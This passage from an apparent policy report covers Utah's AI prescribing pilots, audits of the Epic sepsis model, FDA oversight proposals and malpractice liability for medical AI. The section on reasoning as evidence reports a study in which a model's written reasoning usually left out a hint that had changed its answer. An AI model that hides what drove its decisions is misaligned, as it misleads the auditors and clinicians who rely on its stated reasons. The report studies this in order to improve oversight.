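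The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. It argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invites the board to examine the results and comment on future proposals.

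The state's answer is convincing for the first phase, when suspension would have protected few patients. It is less convincing for the later phases, which were the reason for running the pilot. KUER points out that the state also didn't reveal its medical reviewers' overall conclusions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that five AI specialists oversaw the program and that none of them was a doctor.

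The board compared the system with careful medical practice. Doctronic's application claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects might do better than the usual process, even if it does worse than the process the board described.

The board has gained influence since then. It now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah also brought in outside evaluators in October.

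### Five months of results

Doctronic's system recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests in the first five months and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

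For every 1,000 requests, that means physicians accepted about 655 renewals and wanted to know more about 65. In the second phase, all 65 would reach the pharmacy before a physician looked at them. Most would probably do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, states that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

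These results come from a small sample of cases judged by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each case from the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about a recent bleed, they might have approved a dangerous renewal, and the case would have counted as agreement.

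### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when it let an app from Nolla Health diagnose acne and prescribe treatment. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of her face at five angles and uses her medical history in choosing from eight creams and gels. HealthDay (2026) reports that the service costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicine about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. The app may not prescribe pills or treat minors, pregnant women or anyone with severe acne.

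| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and prescribe for it |
| Physicians approve each prescription first | Originally 250 patients, now 250 renewals in each group of medicines | 100 patients |
| Physicians review each prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
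| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | At least 95% |

Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions. To advance, the company also needs a perfect record on hard stops, the rules that block treatment for patients who shouldn't have the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). A serious adverse event at any stage pauses independent prescribing and brings back physician approval for every patient. Nolla met with the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

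Doctronic's 91 percent would not meet Nolla's standard. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that Doctronic is less reliable, but it is odd that the pilot with the riskier drugs has no published pass mark.

### What the gates can show

If neither system causes serious harm in the first phase, that would prove little about its safety, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it. The second phase is a better test, but even if no patient is seriously harmed, by the 3/*n* rule the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 for Doctronic, with 1,000 patients, and 7.5 per 1,000 for Nolla, with 400.

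Nolla's 95 percent gate is a reasonable filter for ordinary mistakes. A system that physicians agree with 90 percent of the time in the long run would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The rule on hard stops is a weaker test than it sounds because few patients may trigger one. If only five of the first 100 do, a system that misses 20 percent of hard stops would have a 33 percent chance of catching all five.

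Monthly sampling is even worse at finding rare errors. If a system writes one dangerous prescription in a month and physicians check a random tenth of that month's prescriptions, they have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

For acne creams, this is probably enough. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which the patient will notice and can usually reverse by stopping the cream. The first sign of a bad blood thinner renewal might be a stroke or a severe bleed. Utah's AI office accepts in principle that riskier uses need stronger evidence, but Doctronic's contract sets the same schedule for the blood thinner apixaban as for vitamin D.

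The gates also can't establish that a system is better than a doctor, because a system passes them by agreeing with doctors. Utah could learn more by randomly assigning eligible patients to AI or ordinary prescription renewal and comparing missed doses, hospital visits and deaths. Detecting rare harms would require far more patients than either pilot reviews in full.

### How the scope can widen

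Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the Utah pilot deserved thoughtful analysis rather than dismissal. But she found little information about how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation after launch, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time, but the company's founders helped write the study, and it didn't test prescription renewals. Mello also worries that patients who renew by chatbot will miss preventive care they might have received at a visit.

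Her larger concern is scope creep. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she accepts that most of the 190 drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low risk, but warns that agreeing to one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone first intended. She also points out that once customers have adopted a product, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

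Utah's record supports her. The state first allowed prescription renewals, then let the company Legion Health renew some psychiatric medicines, and by October had authorized an app to write first prescriptions. Each company needed its own agreement, so this expansion was public. Changes within an agreement can be less visible. The director of the AI office can amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The plan also lets the company train the system further on patients' outcomes, so the version that reaches the third phase may differ from the one physicians checked in the first.

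Utah has also narrowed Doctronic's scope by removing drugs from its list and making it harder for a group of medicines to advance. A licence that named the permitted drugs, the model version and the evidence needed to add anything would make it easier to notice when a small exception had become general practice.

### States or the FDA

American states license doctors, and the federal government regulates medical devices. A system that prescribes fits both categories. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the system meets the federal definition of a device. He argues that neither set of protections is working, because Utah has waived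 its own rules and the FDA has signaled a hands-off approach to AI. He wants the state to suspend and redesign the pilot.

Aaron's reading of the law seems stronger. Software intended to decide whether a patient should keep taking a drug has a medical purpose, whatever a state calls it. Utah's AI office itself says that its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, and Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits. Utah's approval therefore settles only whether the state will object, but patients could easily mistake it for a finding that the system is safe.

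A licence might help divide the work between the FDA and the states. The FDA is already considering tests of competence for devices that use generative AI, and a state could decide where a system that passed them may work and who must supervise it. Bergman and his co-authors would instead give the testing to the new office they propose. Bressman and Bergman both want a common national standard because states are developing their own rules. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Doctronic has been discussing a move into Wyoming and Arizona. If Utah found a dangerous fault and ended its pilot, that would not stop the company from offering the same system in another state.

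## Who can audit these systems, and what must they be shown?

Before a state can end a pilot or the FDA can order a recall, someone has to find the fault. An audit is a structured check of a system against stated requirements, using records that another person could recheck. The physician in the blood thinner case has to judge one recommendation today, while an auditor can examine ten thousand recommendations a year later, when many of the outcomes are known. She can therefore find some faults without being a better doctor than the system, but only those that show up in what the developer and the hospital let her see.

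### The model, the product and the hospital

A hospital that uses AI to advise on blood thinners relies on a foundation model from one company, a product that another company built on it, and its own way of using the product. Any of these can fail while the others work. The model may be able to identify a recent ulcer as a risk, but the product's instruction to keep answers short may cause it to leave out the warning. Or the product may work everywhere except in a hospital that records ulcers in a part of the chart the product never reads.

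| Object of the audit | Possible auditors | Evidence they need | Skills | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Developer, government AI institute, outside laboratory | Access to each version, training records | Machine learning, some medicine | The developer often controls access |
| Medical product | Manufacturer, EU notified body, FDA, assurance laboratory | The finished product, test data, version history, complaints | Device testing, statistics, medicine | The manufacturer pays for or supplies most of the evidence |
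| Use in one hospital | The hospital, academic researchers, a hired auditor | Logs, patients' records and outcomes | Medicine, data analysis, knowledge of local records | The hospital chose the product and could be sued |

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test powerful models and have no product to sell. But they concentrate on dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they often need the developer's cooperation.

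European notified bodies inspect a manufacturer's technical documents and quality system before a device is sold, then return at least once a year. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, would also let them see training data and, if other evidence was not enough, examine the trained model. Those powers do not yet apply to medical devices.

An assurance laboratory would test medical AI for a fee. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks in a discussion paper whether such outside bodies could hold "sequestered" datasets. These are test cases that developers never see, so the answers can't leak into a model's training data.

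Only the hospital can connect a recommendation with what later happened to the patient. Local checks also find faults that a test elsewhere would miss. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes a program that searched records to find lung cancer patients with certain mutations. The program worked well in Washington state but much worse in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer.

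### What each level of access reveals

An auditor who has access only to a system's outputs can test it by inventing patients and comparing the answers. If she suspects that it restarts blood thinners too soon after a bleed, she might change the date of the bleed from three weeks ago to three months ago and see whether the advice changes. Such tests can reveal wrong or inconsistent answers and unequal treatment of different groups. She can't learn from them why these problems occur, or whether she is testing the version the hospital uses.

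With logs, an auditor could see what information the system received for each patient, which version produced the advice and what the physician did. She might discover that a patient's ulcer was never recorded in the system because the discharge letter was a scanned image. The version history might show that the advice changed on the day the supplier replaced the model. The manufacturer's test data might include only four patients with a recent bleed, in which case a good overall score would be weak evidence that the system works well for such patients.

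Training records can reveal a mistake in what the developers trained a system to learn. Pew cites a program that hospitals used to allocate resources, which used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because the health system spends less on Black patients, the program badly underestimated their needs. An auditor could find the disparity by comparing the program's scores with patients' health, but she would have to know about the cost measure to explain it. She could also examine the model's internal calculations, but methods for interpreting these are still immature and would rarely explain why a large model chose one treatment over another.

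### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented audit failure in medical AI involves a much simpler program, a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. The model repeatedly gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that set off an alert. According to Pew, the model was first used in 2017, and 170 hospitals and care providers adopted it. The FDA did not have to review it before hospitals could use it.

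Epic developed and validated its sepsis model with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

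In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the study mentioned earlier. They tested the model on stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed two-thirds of these cases. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 88 percent were false, so staff would have had to examine about eight of those patients to find one with sepsis.

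Epic's sepsis model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as saying that the model identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, but it must have identified a larger share of that smaller group. Epic cited the 183 patients as evidence that the model was useful, but staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one of them.

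The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from how each side defined sepsis. According to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, though hospitals bill differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh objected that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

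Timestamps later showed how serious this problem was. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They measured the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

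| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked very accurate if an auditor counted all its predictions, but no better than chance if she counted only those that could have told clinicians something new. Part of the drop may have occurred because less information is available early in a hospital stay. But the model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from treatment doctors had already ordered.

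Epic told Pew that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had overlooked two published studies of its performance. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which produced more false alarms. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The objection about adjustment is fairer, but the hospital was already using the model with that threshold, so the study measured the alerts its staff were getting.

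Better evidence for Epic came from a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the warnings led to earlier antibiotics and better patient outcomes. A poor predictor might still help if its alerts prompt a busy nurse to look at a patient again. An audit of a product's accuracy therefore can't show whether using it helps patients at a particular hospital.

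Epic also told TechTarget that its customers had "complete transparency", including the full formula, the inputs and accuracy figures. If so, the problem stayed out of public view for three or four years even though hospitals could inspect the model. An auditor could have noticed the antibiotics in the formula and become suspicious, but she would have needed patients' dated records to find out how much they mattered. Nobody was required to check this or publish the result.

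Results from one hospital were also not enough to judge the model. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. They found that the model was less accurate where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common, even though hospitals with more sepsis had more use for it.

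Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. But outside researchers did not publish a test of it across several health systems until February 2026. By then hundreds of hospitals had used it, some for years.

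That test was mostly favorable. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. It fell only slightly when they counted just the predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, so Epic appears to have fixed much of the original fault.

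The alert threshold and the excluded patients still matter to an auditor. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available. The reported accuracy therefore leaves out patients who had already met the criteria for sepsis by then, who made up between 10 and 30 percent of cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version.

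### A confidential file for the FDA

Epic built its own model, but the maker of a generative device often rents one and may know little about it. The FDA has suggested that model developers make a voluntary, confidential filing called a Foundation Model Device Master File. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to existing practice with drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell drug companies exactly how it makes them, but the FDA needs to know before it approves a drug in that capsule.

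According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical benchmarks and across patient groups, and its safeguards. It could also cover the developer's commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. The FDA would not be approving the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe.

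The file would help the FDA notice that 30 products share the same weakness. It would help a hospital much less, because the hospital couldn't read it. The developer would decide what to include, so a reviewer would learn only about failures that the developer had looked for and chosen to disclose. If the FDA adopts the idea, it should at least require each file to identify the exact version it describes, since a file about last year's model could give false reassurance about this year's.

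### Monitoring and incident reports

The FDA's paper describes three kinds of postmarket monitoring, according to Wilson Sonsini. A manufacturer could rerun its benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Or the manufacturer could watch for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or a component of the model. Lenz points out that current quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative device may get worse even if its design stays the same.

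The agency also asks whether software agents could help with monitoring and how to evaluate those agents. An agent could read every prescription, while no hospital could afford to have doctors do so. But if the agent used the same foundation model as the product, it might approve the product's mistakes. A hospital could test the agent by planting known errors among the prescriptions, though this would show only how well it catches errors that people know how to plant.

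The FDA has raised the idea of accepting less certainty before sale in return for better monitoring. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before, for other devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Its caution seems sensible, because patients bear the risk while the monitoring is still collecting data.

The United States already requires incident reporting for medical devices. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must generally tell the FDA within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

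These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. Advisory software that isn't regulated as a device is also exempt from mandatory reporting, and Pew notes that hospitals weren't required to report harm from the Epic model to any central body. Omissions are even harder to report. If no alert sounds and a patient's sepsis goes untreated for six hours, her doctors may see only a late diagnosis. Reports also don't include the total number of patients exposed, so 40 reports could mean 40 injuries among 1,000 patients or among a million. The FDA's own estimate suggests that only 0.5 percent of device incidents are reported to it, which would mean one report for every 200 incidents.

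### What a monthly sample can find

Suppose a hospital's system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. A pharmacist checks 100 at random each month. The chance that her sample contains at least one serious error is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. If she recognizes half of the errors she sees, she will find one in only about 5 percent of months. She has a 55 percent chance of finding nothing in a year. On average she will need about 20 months to find her first error, and by then about 20 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

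Checking all 1,000 prescriptions would raise her chance of finding an error to 39 percent a month, but take ten times as much work. She could instead check the 100 riskiest, such as blood thinners for patients with a recent bleed. If those contain 60 percent of the errors, she would find one in about 26 percent of months. Hospitals could also combine their findings. If 40 of them used the same product and each checked 100 random prescriptions, at least one would find an error in about 86 percent of months.

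A stronger system would make fewer errors, and a reviewer would probably recognize a smaller share of them. If the pharmacist recognized only one in ten errors, she would find one in about 1 percent of months by checking her random sample of 100, and in only about 10 percent by checking every prescription.

An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with cases of harm. She could collect the records of everyone who came to hospital with a severe bleed or a stroke within 30 days of a prescription, then look for what those patients had in common. A single bleed proves little, because it can follow a correct decision. But if bleeds among patients with recent ulcers doubled after an update, she would have good reason to suspect the update, even if each prescription had looked sensible to the pharmacist.

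### Can the system's own reasoning serve as evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may find this text in the logs. Suppose the model wrote that the woman should restart her blood thinner because her stroke risk is high and her ulcer has healed. The auditor can check these reasons against her medical record. If the record contains no evidence that the ulcer has healed, the auditor has found a mistake.

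The written reasoning is weaker evidence of how the system reached its decision, because the model may leave out something that influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this by giving models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an auditor can't assume that they report everything that influenced them.

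She can test the stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If the system still recommends restarting when the record shows a bleeding ulcer, its claim about healing probably did not determine the advice. She should repeat the test several times, since a model can answer the same question differently. She also needs the same model version and inputs, so the test may be impossible if the supplier has retired the model. Some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, and summarizing is another step where information could be lost.

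### Secrets, patient records and fees

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information from competitors. An auditor can work on the developer's own computers, sign a confidentiality agreement, and publish her conclusions but not the model's code. But if the developer can block publication, other hospitals may keep using a product that she knows is faulty. The University of Michigan reports that Singh wants more regulatory oversight and governance of clinical software, and more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

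Logs also contain private medical information. Wong and colleagues protected it by having each site analyze its own patients and share only the results. Hospitals can also remove identifying details, but this can remove evidence that auditors need. The simplest method under American privacy law keeps only the year of each date, and without more precise dates nobody could have shown that the Epic model's alerts often came after treatment had begun. A hospital can instead shift all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the order of events, but it needs an expert to confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

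European manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so a strict one may lose customers. The system failed badly when the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years and its notified body, which announced its visits in advance, kept certifying the company. European law now also requires unannounced inspections. Manufacturers could also pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire auditors, so that no company chose its own. The Michigan researchers had more independence from Epic than an auditor paid by Epic would have, because they worked for a hospital that used its model and wanted to know whether it worked. But hospitals can't count on someone volunteering to do such a study.

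### Audit laws for frontier developers

State lawmakers have also considered audits of AI in general. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful general models. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A register like that might help a hospital choose an auditor, but enrollment wouldn't show that the auditor understood medicine.

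Whether such laws protect patients depends on what auditors must look for. Laws about frontier models usually target catastrophes. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model that gave bad advice about blood thinners to 2,000 patients at 400 clinics could cause more than 50 serious bleeds without meeting that definition, because each patient would be harmed separately. An auditor could therefore correctly report that the developer had complied with such a law without ever testing the model's advice about blood thinners.

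## Who is accountable when the system causes harm?

An audit can show that a system has harmed patients at hundreds of clinics, but each patient will also want to know who must answer for her injury. Accountability means having to explain a decision and face the consequences, such as losing a licence or a contract. It differs from legal liability, which means having to pay for the harm, and from moral responsibility, which means deserving blame for it.

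Blame, the duty to explain a decision, and the duty to pay for harm can fall on different people. A physician who carefully follows well-tested advice may deserve no blame when it turns out to be wrong, yet still have to explain the decision to the hospital. A developer may have to pay for a defect that none of its staff could have foreseen. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* and add that complying with regulations does not settle liability, because a hospital can use a compliant product negligently.

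### Three versions of one case

To win a negligence case in the United States, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her. A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that courts traditionally defined this standard by what physicians normally do, but some now define it by what a reasonable physician would do. Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, for example because of an unsafe design or a missing warning. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

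Suppose the physician in the blood thinner case follows the system's advice to restart the drug today, the advice is wrong, and the woman bleeds. He can't defend himself just by saying the software told him to. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, which takes the insurers' point of view, warns that whoever signs off on an AI's conclusion is liable for it. But if most physicians would also have restarted the drug, he probably met the standard of care. He is more likely to be held liable if the advice was unusual, or if he could have found the mistake by reading the chart.

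The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and could be negligent itself if it bought the system without testing it or ignored earlier bleeds. The developer could be liable for a defective design, but would argue that it had warned the physician, who made the decision. Full FDA approval may protect the developer, because in 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices approved that way. Devices with 510(k) clearance mostly lack this protection.

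Now suppose the advice is right, but the physician overrides it and the woman has a stroke while she waits. The product worked, so she has no obvious claim against the developer. Her case against the physician depends on whether a reasonable doctor could have waited, and he can meet that standard even though he was wrong. The jury could see from the hospital's log what advice he rejected and when. Courts have not settled how much weight that advice should carry.

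In either version, causation may be the hardest thing to prove. American courts usually ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury. If the risk of injury is *p*₀ with the right decision and *p*₁ with the wrong one, the share of injuries due to the mistake is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

The probability that the mistake caused the harm exceeds one half only if the mistake more than doubles the risk. Suppose the delay raises the risk of a stroke that month from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. Two-thirds of the strokes are then due to the delay, and a patient can probably prove causation. If wrongly restarting the drug raises the risk of a severe bleed from 40 in 1,000 to 60 in 1,000, only a third of the bleeds are due to the mistake. Without other evidence, all 60 patients would lose, although 20 of them would not otherwise have bled. Some states soften this rule by compensating patients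 for a lost chance of a better outcome.

In the last version, an app renews the woman's old prescription without a physician, as Utah now allows under certain conditions, and she bleeds. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* explains that the legal focus then moves to the product's design and safeguards. If the app never asked about recent bleeding, her lawyer could point to a safer design that needed only one more question. If the app asked every relevant question but weighed the answers badly, her case is much harder, because even a system that is right 99 times in 100 is sometimes wrong, and one wrong answer does not prove a defect. It is also unsettled whether a court should compare the app with a reasonable physician or with the best rival software.

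Such claims have begun to reach the courts. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Suit after ChatGPT Advised Fatal Drug Taper*, a Substack post by McCullough that is hostile to the company, describes a suit filed by the parents of a 31-year-old man in California in October 2026. The post repeats the parents' allegations, which a court would still have to test.

### The HeartWise case

An Alabama case about screening software, which the court's account does not describe as AI, shows how responsibility can get lost between a developer and a clinic. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, had his heart checked at a clinic that licensed software from HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements, HeartWise employees in Texas entered them into the software, and the report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. A nurse practitioner reviewed the report with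 him and, by his mother's account, gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. HeartWise's representative said the company left clinical judgment to the clinic.

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, for several reasons, but let a fraud claim against it continue (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). The court found substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its program. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors on procedural grounds. None of these rulings found anyone liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise escaped liability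 because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but the 2023 ruling left the fraud claim open.

A developer may be liable for its advertising even if its contract leaves every decision to doctors. For example, a company could face a claim if it marketed "medical superintelligence" to the public while requiring doctors by contract to check every answer.

### When refusing the advice becomes the risk

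The standard of care has so far made unusual AI advice risky to follow. If most physicians would wait a month to restart a drug, one who restarts it today on a computer's advice departs from normal practice. Legal scholars have warned that this risk could discourage doctors from using good systems.

The risk could reverse as AI improves and spreads, because under the customary standard, a physician who ignored a tool that most colleagues relied on would be departing from normal practice. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports that 72 percent of 2,051 American physicians surveyed in 2026 used AI, up from 38 percent in 2023. But the most common use, at 39 percent, was summarizing research and standards of care, and the survey does not show that doctors customarily let AI choose treatments.

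A court can find doctors negligent even when they followed the custom of their profession. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and would have caught the disease in time to prevent much of the damage. A lawyer could make the same argument against a doctor who did not consult an AI system that costs a few dollars.

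Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which the law may reasonably expect a doctor to consider a technology. They would require the technology to be validated, accessible and integrated into practice. By that test, a rural doctor whose clinic can't afford a system should not be liable for failing to consult it.

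The hospital's records could make it harder for a physician to defend overriding the system. In the blood thinner case, the system is already right in 69 percent of its disagreements with the physician, and at 99 percent accuracy it would be right in 96 percent. A physician who overrode it and was wrong would have to explain why he thought this patient was an exception.

He might have a good answer, such as the ibuprofen missing from her record, but legal risk could still push him to agree. It could also push the endocrinologist to order a biopsy. Fear of lawsuits already seems to affect care. Madeira and colleagues cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists in which most said they practised defensively under perceived legal pressure.

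### Whom people blame

Experiments with potential jurors suggest that the law is already less of a barrier to using AI advice than the scholars feared. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the usual dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, and her doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose. In every version, the treatment harms her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower rating means a greater risk of liability.

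For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, German laypeople and German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians there have much of the influence that jurors have in America.

| Participants | AI advised usual dose, doctor agreed | AI advised unusual dose, doctor agreed | AI advised unusual dose, doctor gave usual one | AI advised usual dose, doctor gave unusual one |
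|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 Americans, repeat study | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

The penalty for disagreeing with AI is clearest in the two columns where the doctor gave the usual dose. In 2020, Americans rated that decision 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it. The gap was 0.42 points in the repeat study, and 0.24 points among German physicians, which was not statistically significant. A doctor who gives standard care therefore seems to lose some protection when an AI has recommended something else, though perhaps less than in 2020.

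Tacconelli and colleagues found that when an AI recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected the advice did not look clearly more reasonable than one who accepted it. They call the two decisions statistically equivalent in all three of their samples, but their test would have missed differences of up to half a standard deviation.

Real trials may turn out differently because participants heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate, and judged only one invented case in each study. The 2020 study also excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, though including them did not change the result. Neither study tested how jurors would respond if they learned that the system was usually more accurate than doctors, which would probably increase the penalty for overriding it.

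### The reviewer who takes the blame

A hospital could have a physician approve 240 AI prescriptions in a four-hour shift. With one minute for each, the physician could catch an obvious overdose but could not reconsider the treatment. If a drug made a patient bleed, the physician's signature would still be on the prescription. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

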